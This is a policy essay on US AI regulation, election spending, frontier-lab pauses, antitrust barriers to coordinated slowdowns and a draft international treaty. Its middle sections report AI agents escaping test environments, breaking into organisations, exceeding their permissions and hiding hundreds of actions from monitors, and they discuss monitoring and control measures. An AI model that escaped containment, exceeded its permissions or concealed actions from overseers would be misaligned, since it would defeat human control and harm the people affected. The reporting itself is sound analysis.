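The first big fight was over California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophes and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The legislature passed it comfortably, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it covered only the largest models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which mainly requires disclosure.

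This is what Culpepper's theory predicts for a year in which AI hardly featured in the elections. But Newsom may have believed his own argument, which was reasonable, and a single veto cannot show that lobbying decided the outcome.

The proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws is a better test because attention to it grew while Congress was considering it. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill of more than a thousand pages, with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, later said she had not known the clause was there. Then state governors, attorneys general and child-safety campaigners found out about it and objected loudly. On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

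The margin exaggerates how unpopular the idea was. A compromise had just collapsed, the clause was clearly going to lose, and even Senator Ted Cruz, its leading supporter, voted to remove it. Many opponents were also defending laws about children or deepfakes. The vote shows that the industry could not openly take away the states' powers, but it is weak evidence of how many senators worried about catastrophes.

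After the moratorium failed in Congress, President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. The order did not need a vote in Congress, but it cannot repeal state laws, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, also won favourable decisions from the executive branch until its business became front-page news. As Lau and colleagues recount, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang. By the following May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had yet shipped. In late October 2026, a scandal broke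 over Huang's relationship with a woman whom US officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Within a month, the Commerce Department had closed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips abroad, and had blacklisted Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer suspected of smuggling. House leaders of both parties supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill.

Attention had much less effect on safety rules. In September 2026, even after the Hugging Face break-in and warnings from the industry, Congress was not close to acting, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its lead over China. Trump called the issue a "hoax". Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on a bill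 with Democrat Amy Klobuchar but did not know whether it would advance. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at a policy lunch that month.

Company lobbying is at most part of the explanation. The industry was no longer united, since some of its leaders were asking for a slowdown, and many voters accept Johnson's argument about China. Disagreement over preemption held up the main bipartisan bill. The party that controlled Congress's agenda was also more reluctant to regulate, and until November its members had no election results to show whether that reluctance would lose them votes.

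### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs tried to influence those results. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors. Public First wants stricter rules, and Anthropic is an important backer. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that the money did not go to elections.

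NDTV Profit reported that Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI regulation, spent at least $54 million, and that 41 of the 48 candidates it supported (85%) won seats in Congress, with two races still uncalled. Public First, which supports strict regulation, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates (59%) won.

The percentages don't show which network had more influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates would have won anyway. The effect of a network's money on the results is

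W − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

where W is the number of its candidates who won and each p is the chance that one of them would have won without the money. Suppose that 40 of a network's 48 candidates had a 98% chance and the other eight had a 50% chance. It should then expect about 43 winners without spending anything, so winning 41 races would be slightly disappointing. A network that backed 17 candidates with even chances should expect 8.5 winners, and winning ten would be a modest success. These chances are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but Leading the Future did favour safe seats. Stan reports that it spent about $10 million on the general election, most of it in such seats. Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending up to late October went to contested general-election races.

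Counting candidates also ignores how much was spent on each race. White's *Election results* tracks spending by both AI and cryptocurrency super PACs. In the primaries, where parties choose their candidates, these groups got the result they wanted in 80 of 88 seats (91%), but only 72% of their spending was on the winning side. In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on a Republican candidate for the Senate, Darline Graham, who lost a seat that her party normally wins. Her opponent had called her "Data Center Darline". But Republicans did badly overall, so her loss may have had little to do with AI.

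Helping a candidate win also doesn't determine how they will vote. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails after the election. The network also spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who publicly backed state AI rules that its funders oppose. It may have mainly wanted access. A member of Congress who delays a bill or softens a clause out of gratitude can help a donor more than one who gives a speech in favour of the industry, and election results would not show that influence.

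### The Bores primary

The most expensive election fight over AI was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, finished second. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him.

Bores lost, as Leading the Future wanted, but it is hard to attribute the result to the network's spending, since the losing side spent nearly twice as much. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the network did not gain an obvious ally. It may even have raised Bores's profile, although it is impossible to say how he would have done if both networks had stayed out of the race.

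The network's real target may have been other legislators. A state senator considering an AI bill now knows that it could attract $8 million of hostile advertising. If that persuades ten legislators to drop their bills, the spending will have been very effective, though nobody will be able to count the bills that were dropped. Legislators could draw the opposite lesson from Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped to write Colorado's AI law, because both won seats in Congress with Public First's help.

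The fight also hurt Leading the Future. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation amid protests from OpenAI's employees, and that Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. Stan reports that by October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working. This fits Culpepper's view that business is strongest when it works quietly. A huge advertising campaign draws attention to the issue and to who is paying.

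Published totals for all this spending differ by tens of millions of dollars, mostly because they count different things.

| Source | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| NDTV Profit | Leading the Future | At least $54 million |
| NDTV Profit | Public First, by its own count | More than $63 million |
| Stan | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| Sledge | Both networks, primaries only | $50.7 million |
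| White | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs, primaries for 88 seats | $133.8 million |

The first two figures add up to at least $117 million, $38 million more than Stan's total for Congress. Some of the difference is money for state races, such as the Florida governorship. The rest may include general advertising and running costs that a tracker of individual races would miss. For the Bores primary, Sledge's total of $21.3 million is close to the $23 million that Stan's figures imply. Even the highest estimate for the two networks is much less than the $445 million that Elon Musk alone put into the elections.

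### What voters had in mind

Voters had apparently become much more interested in AI. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a review by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. If all of those voters had been worried about an AI catastrophe, Congress would be under heavy pressure to prevent one.

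But the question combined AI and data centres. Voters could have said yes because they feared extinction, because they cared only about the electricity a new data centre would use, or because they wanted the construction jobs it would bring. The share for whom AI itself was a major factor could therefore be anything from almost nothing to 56%, and the share who were thinking about catastrophe is smaller still. The NBC exit poll also found that two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, but that figure covers every kind of harm, from job losses to misinformation.

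The figure is much lower when people have to rank issues. In The Argument's poll in early June, 6% of registered voters included AI among their top two issues. Part of the increase since then is probably real, because the Hugging Face break-in and the campaign came later. But the figures also differ because a voter can call six issues major factors and can choose only two as top issues.

An open question is a harder test still, because fewer people mention AI when they aren't given a list to choose from, as Rethink Priorities found when it asked about extinction. For decades, Gallup has asked Americans an open question about the country's most important problem. The best evidence of a lasting change would be for AI to rise in the answers and stay there, near familiar problems such as prices and immigration.

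Votes on data centres are more reliable evidence than polls because they had real consequences. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Crowell & Moring counts more than 40 successful measures, and NDTV Profit reports that 43 cities voted for restrictions. The sources may count measures and places differently, but they all describe an overwhelming defeat for the builders. These votes aren't a random sample of the country, though, because measures get onto the ballot where opponents have already organised, and a town that wants a data centre has no reason to vote on banning one.

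These votes show that an organised local majority can beat a rich industry, as Olson's and Wilson's theories predict when the costs fall on neighbours. The same majority might not vote for limits on AI models. A campaign against superintelligence could try to recruit opponents of data centres, but it would first need to find out how many of them object to anything about AI besides the buildings.

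### What a divided government can pass

The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. The new Congress meets in January 2027. The table shows what those majorities could do if every member voted and all the Democrats agreed.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
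|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate on it in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Winning the four Republican votes needed to reach 60 in the Senate looks possible, since several Republican senators have sponsored AI bills. Democrats could also abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority. But Trump strongly and publicly opposes limits on AI, and overriding his veto would take 42 Republican votes across the two chambers. A permanent ban on superintelligence is therefore very unlikely to become law before he leaves office in January 2029, unless he changes his mind.

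Narrower measures have better prospects. The annual defence bill is a promising place for chip restrictions, and perhaps later for incident reporting, because it has to pass in some form and a president who dislikes one clause must accept it or veto the whole bill. Trump vetoed it in 2020, and Congress overrode him. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that she saw "real dealmaking potential" in the next Congress, WPXI reported. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats fit their proposals to the legislative framework that the White House published in March. However, the framework's priorities include children's safety, electricity costs and intellectual property, so a deal on those terms could leave out catastrophic risks.

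On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill that would change federal permit rules and protect households from energy costs caused by data centres, Crowell & Moring reports. The majority exceeded the two-thirds needed to override a veto, although the vote was only procedural. The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors at the time. Congress seems to be responding to the part of the AI issue that affects voters' energy bills.

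Democrats don't need Trump's signature to block another moratorium on state laws, which now has almost no chance in the House, or to demand documents and question executives in public. Hearings cannot stop a company from training a model, but they can keep the issue in the news, and the public needs that attention, according to Culpepper's theory. Democrats still have to agree among themselves. Hakeem Jeffries, who expects to become speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own powers.

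State governments may act sooner than the federal government. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. A state with a large economy can influence AI developers everywhere, as California has, and Trump cannot veto state laws. But he can ask the courts to strike them down or offer Congress a deal that replaces strict state rules with weak federal ones.

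### What officials think

Politicians might fail to act because they disagree with the public or because they agree but cannot get a law passed. The best survey of American officials, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), covers only local ones. It polled 524 elected officials from counties, cities and towns in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

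| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| The same, among Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| The same, among Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

Local officials moved towards regulation before AI became a mass political issue, and the gap between the parties halved. Other events that year besides ChatGPT may have contributed to the change. Among the officials, 72% favoured rules to ensure that AI systems in use are safe, robust and fair, but 58% opposed a universal basic income.

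Local officials who want regulation cannot pass a federal law, and members of Congress face party leaders, national donors and arguments about China that local officials can mostly ignore. The survey also predates the agents, break-ins and elections of 2026. Still, it makes it less likely that elected officials in general are hostile to regulating AI, and it suggests that the obstacles depend on who controls the agenda and who holds the veto.

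It also found that 52% of the officials would not feel adequately informed if they had to make decisions about AI, while 30% would. Members of Congress have larger staffs, but the subject is no easier for them, and the companies that build frontier models hold much of the best technical knowledge about them. Legislators who must ask a developer what a rule would do are in the position Culpepper describes, where business has the most influence over the details.

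## Whether companies hold back under competition

Frontier developers sometimes hold back despite competition. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work that their rivals were free to continue, for periods of between 11 days and several weeks. But in February that year, Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, mainly because of what other developers might do.

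A developer that falls behind has a lot to lose. OpenAI's finance chief put its revenue at more than $20 billion a year in 2025. By late September 2026 the yearly rate was close to $70 billion, according to Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), citing unnamed sources. Reuters, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026), gave a similar figure for Anthropic at the end of July. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. All three reports are unconfirmed. Investment plans are better documented because listed companies announce them to shareholders. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware, and Amazon and Alphabet later increased their planned investment.

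A company that pauses training can keep selling the models it already has. The main drawback of a pause is the risk that a rival will have a better model first.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If a model in training became capable enough to need stronger security than Anthropic had, the company would pause training until that security was in place. If it could not make a model already in use safe enough, it would withdraw the model.

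Under an exception in a footnote, Anthropic might lower its own standards if a rival passed or was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) made delay depend on competitors. Its strongest promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, in one year. The last row of the table describes a gap left by the other rows, not a term of the policy.

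| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model, while Anthropic has one or soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every rival with such a model has contained the risk | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
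| A rival has a much better precaution that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | A "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| A close rival is careless, or nobody knows how careful it is | No delay |

The old policy required Anthropic to pause unless a rival's conduct gave it a reason to continue. The new one lets Anthropic continue unless it has good evidence that its rivals are far behind or careful. This change in the default matters more than any single clause, because companies usually know little about each other's unreleased models. The new policy resembles the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes only as much care as its lead allows.

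Anthropic argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore changed the policy in response to competition before it had been forced to choose between pausing and keeping up. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports a second justification, which has less to do with rivals. The old policy required expensive safeguards or a pause once a model crossed a threshold, which gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one.

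The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded no developer's safety commitments were worth anything. The footnote in the old policy makes the change less abrupt than that reaction suggests. But a promise gives outsiders little protection if the company can rewrite it when it expects keeping it to become burdensome. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, still had an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors.

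By September, some observers thought Anthropic was winning the race. That probably did not trigger the promise in the first row, because OpenAI was close behind and the policy requires clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up. Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence is clear.

### Work that companies did stop

OpenAI's first pause followed the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Smaller training runs continued, Fortune reported. OpenAI wrote that stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier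 research".

In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped all training of its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

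| Measure | What stopped | How long | What rivals released meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and the largest planned training run | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | Grok 4.6 (xAI), Muse Glimmer (Meta), a test model from DeepSeek |
| OpenAI's September pause | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic), Gemini 4 Argon (Google, limited access) |
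| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | The public release planned for October | Open-ended when reported | Gemini 4 Argon, two days after the news |
| Anthropic's summer pause | Outside hacking tests and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Probably the same August models |

Both companies stopped work while rivals were releasing models, so competition does not prevent every kind of restraint. But the pauses were much shorter than the "extra year or two" that Amodei thinks safety research could use. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 the day after publishing its account of the pause. Both companies still appear to be among the leading developers.

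A company that cared only about profit might also have paused, because a developer whose agents break into strangers' computers can expect lawsuits, official investigations and nervous customers. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of caution, because OpenAI gave up a product over a fault found in its own tests. But it could still sell GPT-6 Astra, so it lost an upgrade rather than its main product. None of these cases shows what a company would do if a long pause meant losing its lead to a rival.

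The end of the September pause also shows how little outsiders can check. OpenAI had used teams of AI agents to attack its research systems, and some of the agents escaped and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws before it resumed training, but it did not announce the restart until three weeks later, on 23 October. A rival that had slowed down to match OpenAI could have spent those weeks waiting for a company that was already training again. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported that an earlier review had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

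### Attempts to slow down together

On 28 July, employees of the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", the letter behind the congressional bill to monitor self-improving AI. Its signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, Fortune reported. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted by CNN). Some news reports presented the letter as a demand to slow down immediately, but a person could sign it without thinking that the time to slow down had come.

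OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Meta was divided, with its chief scientist signing on the same day that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

Six weeks later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that the time had come. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His plan had three steps:

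1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not slow anything down by itself but would let others check a promise to slow down. Amodei also said that "pacing" did not mean halting training.

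*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Altman also promised to let evaluators into OpenAI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own Muse models over safety concerns. Companies would not need an agreement if they already held back when necessary, but Amodei claims that competition makes them hold back too little.

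On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Each company promised four layers of control: monitoring its models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent outside evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the other three layers. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

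Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord has no common auditor or single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so each company can choose its own evaluator. The four layers might well catch a misbehaving model, but they would not slow down a model that passed its tests, and they give no company any assurance that its rivals will wait.

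In November, Amodei (2026) asked for more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the frontier. He still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

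### How competition law gets in the way

Any company can lawfully decide on its own to slow down, but it runs a legal risk when it tells a rival that it will slow down if the rival does, which is the assurance that companies in a race need.

The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When companies agree to produce less, customers usually pay more. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that an agreement to slow AI development could look like a deal between competitors to restrict output or innovation. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 an engineers' society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court answered that arguments that competition itself is harmful should go to Congress.

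Nine days after Amodei's essay, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported a suit claiming that the four companies had coordinated a slowdown, which could harm paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will need evidence of an agreement, and chief executives can praise the same essay without having made one. But the suit gives company lawyers a good reason to advise against further talks.

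AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", a way for established companies to protect themselves from newcomers. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

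The two sides are partly discussing different kinds of cooperation. In 2014 the two federal competition agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. By analogy, OpenAI could probably tell Google how its agents escaped. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that this does not settle whether the two companies could agree on when to release their next models. Only that kind of agreement would slow the race, and Kanter's answer covers it much less well than it covers sharing technical information.

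How much government permission would help depends on its form.

| Form | What it would change | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| The Justice Department reviews a specific plan | Companies learn whether the department intends to sue | Customers, states and foreign regulators could still sue |
| Congress grants an exemption | Companies could sign a contract with penalties for speeding up | Unwilling developers could stay out |
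| Congress or a regulator sets a limit for everyone | Companies need no agreement with each other | Developers abroad could continue |

An antitrust exemption could ease companies' legal worries and also let them enforce agreements to slow down. Courts do not enforce illegal contracts, so a company cannot now sue a rival that breaks such an agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each side gains one point by racing, so a two-point penalty would leave each side worse off for racing. The same contract could also let companies keep prices high or shut out a newcomer, which is a good reason to limit any exemption to stated safety measures and have officials supervise it. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, Amodei wrote that regulating all US frontier companies would work best because it covers those unwilling to cooperate.

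### Alarm, advantage or self-protection

Sincere alarm is the simplest explanation for the calls to slow down. Pachocki and Zhao signed a warning about their own industry, and Zhao signed while his chief executive was mocking such warnings. The alarm also followed events that would frighten most people who understood them. But employees of these companies often own shares in them, and signing a letter about future tools does not reduce the value of those shares.

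Critics suspect the leading companies want to stay ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors, had been profitable for two straight quarters and was preparing to go public, with talk of a $30 trillion market. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which few newcomers could afford.

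Whether a slowdown would help the leader depends on its design. Suppose a follower is six months behind. If everyone has to work at half speed, the follower needs 12 months to reach the leader's present level, and the lead doubles. If nobody may exceed the leader's present level for a year, the follower catches up after six months. Amodei wants limits on the rate of progress, which resemble the first design. He also promised that coordinated pacing would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage". But he may have written that to reassure other companies, and Musk supported him although xAI was not in the lead. A leader that backed the second design would be much harder to accuse of self-interest.

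The companies may also hope that modest promises will keep stricter laws away. This explanation fits the accord best. All six companies could sign it without slowing down, and they signed it less than four weeks after Sanders and Casar announced a bill to dissolve any company that builds superintelligence. The explanation fits Amodei's November proposals less well. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents his five principles as a minimum and opposes broad preemption of state laws. OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. It called for mandatory national regulation in September, while its president was a major donor to Leading the Future, which opposes strict rules.

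These motives can coexist: an executive who is afraid of AI may still prefer the remedy that suits his company. Each company's lobbying when a strict bill is close to passing should help to tell them apart. If alarm is the main motive, Anthropic and OpenAI should lobby for binding speed limits even after losing a favourable clause, such as an antitrust exemption or a rule that is hard on newcomers. If they mainly want an advantage, their support should fade once the bill lets the companies behind them catch up. If they mainly want protection from stricter law, they should praise the bill's aims while asking Congress to make it voluntary, delay it or use it to override state laws.

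## An international agreement: proposals and talks

Even a law that slowed every American developer equally would leave developers abroad free to continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next-closest developer would probably need a couple of years. These are rough guesses from late 2025, and they cover catching up with the best existing models, not building superintelligence. Still, they suggest that a national ban would gain months, while Scher and colleagues think it could take decades to learn how to build superintelligence safely.

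### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose president gave the Harvard talk on AI and extinction. They drafted most of a treaty in legal language, with a commentary on each article. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. The council could act only if both agreed, and either country could veto decisions of the technical body that would run the system day to day.

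The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that, so the draft limits computation and presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, courts could struggle to decide what counts as a "broad range" of tasks. The computation limits avoid that problem, but they also ban many harmless models.

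| Arithmetic operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved methods only, and permission from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

The treaty's upper limit on training computation is a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much computation to train as the treaty would allow. People could keep using such models but could not train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

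For training between the two limits, a developer would have to show the technical body its code and training data in advance. Inspectors from both countries would then have to be on site and approve the training in writing. If the model showed worrying abilities, the technical body could order a halt. It could also make exceptions, even above the upper limit, for medical technology, self-driving cars and other uses it considered safe.

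The rules on chips measure computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. Governments would have 120 days to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) to a site they had declared to the technical body. They would update their lists of these chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified that it had been destroyed.

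The most intrusive part of the treaty is its ban on research that would make general AI more capable or make verification harder. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

If a country cheated or refused to join, members would first use diplomacy, sanctions and a ban on selling it chips. If that failed, they could try to disrupt its AI development. Gathering chips at known sites would also make them easier for other countries to disable, so the treaty ultimately depends on a threat of sabotage or force.

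### Who decides when a ban ends

MIRI's draft has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions after researchers have spent years solving problems of AI control and agree that their methods work. Even then, development would continue only in a project under worldwide monitoring. They leave the exact conditions open.

Tens of thousands of people signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controllably, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Under MIRI's proposal, by contrast, two governments could end the ban without anyone else's consent.

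The Statement does not explain whose consent would count or how to measure it. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, while Indians and Chinese, who tend to be more optimistic about AI, together make up more than a third. An opinion poll would be a poor way to measure it, because support for a ban depends heavily on the alternatives offered. A referendum would settle the wording in advance, but neither China nor the United States holds national referendums.

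### What inspectors could see

Verification would begin at the chip factories. Taiwan's TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could account for most new ones by recording what leaves its plants and following each shipment. They would miss chips from any factory a government kept secret. Taiwan's disputed status makes it hard for Taiwan to sign a treaty alongside China. But it already accepts international nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement.

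Chips already sold are harder to find. Governments could look for them using sales records, data on electricity use, tips from employees and searches at short notice. But smugglers leave misleading paperwork, and owners who rent out their chips may not know what their customers are doing.

Large data centres are visible from space and draw a lot of power, although neither fact reveals what the chips inside are doing. A simple formula shows how large a secret project would have to be. To complete C operations in T seconds on chips that each perform r operations per second, a developer needs

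N = C / (r × T)

chips, if they run at full speed. An H100 performs up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. In 120 days, about 10,000 of them could complete 10²⁶ operations. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, they would draw 14 megawatts, which would be difficult to hide. But 100 chips could pass the treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ in the same time while drawing only 140 kilowatts, about as much as a large supermarket. Real training is less efficient and might need two or three times as many chips, but they would still fit in an ordinary building. Power records could therefore expose a project on the scale of today's frontier models, but not one that merely broke the treaty.

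Inspectors would have to tell whether the chips in a declared data centre were training a new model or running an existing one. The two can look alike because a model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time attempting tasks, as it does for customers. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would at first need continuous physical access, since remote verification methods are immature.

Their draft also mainly covers training and places few limits on the use of existing models. They warn that once a model can automate much of AI research, governments would also have to control its use, which would require more invasive inspections. If Amodei is right that AI has already begun to speed up the development of its successors, governments may need those inspections much sooner than is assumed in the draft.

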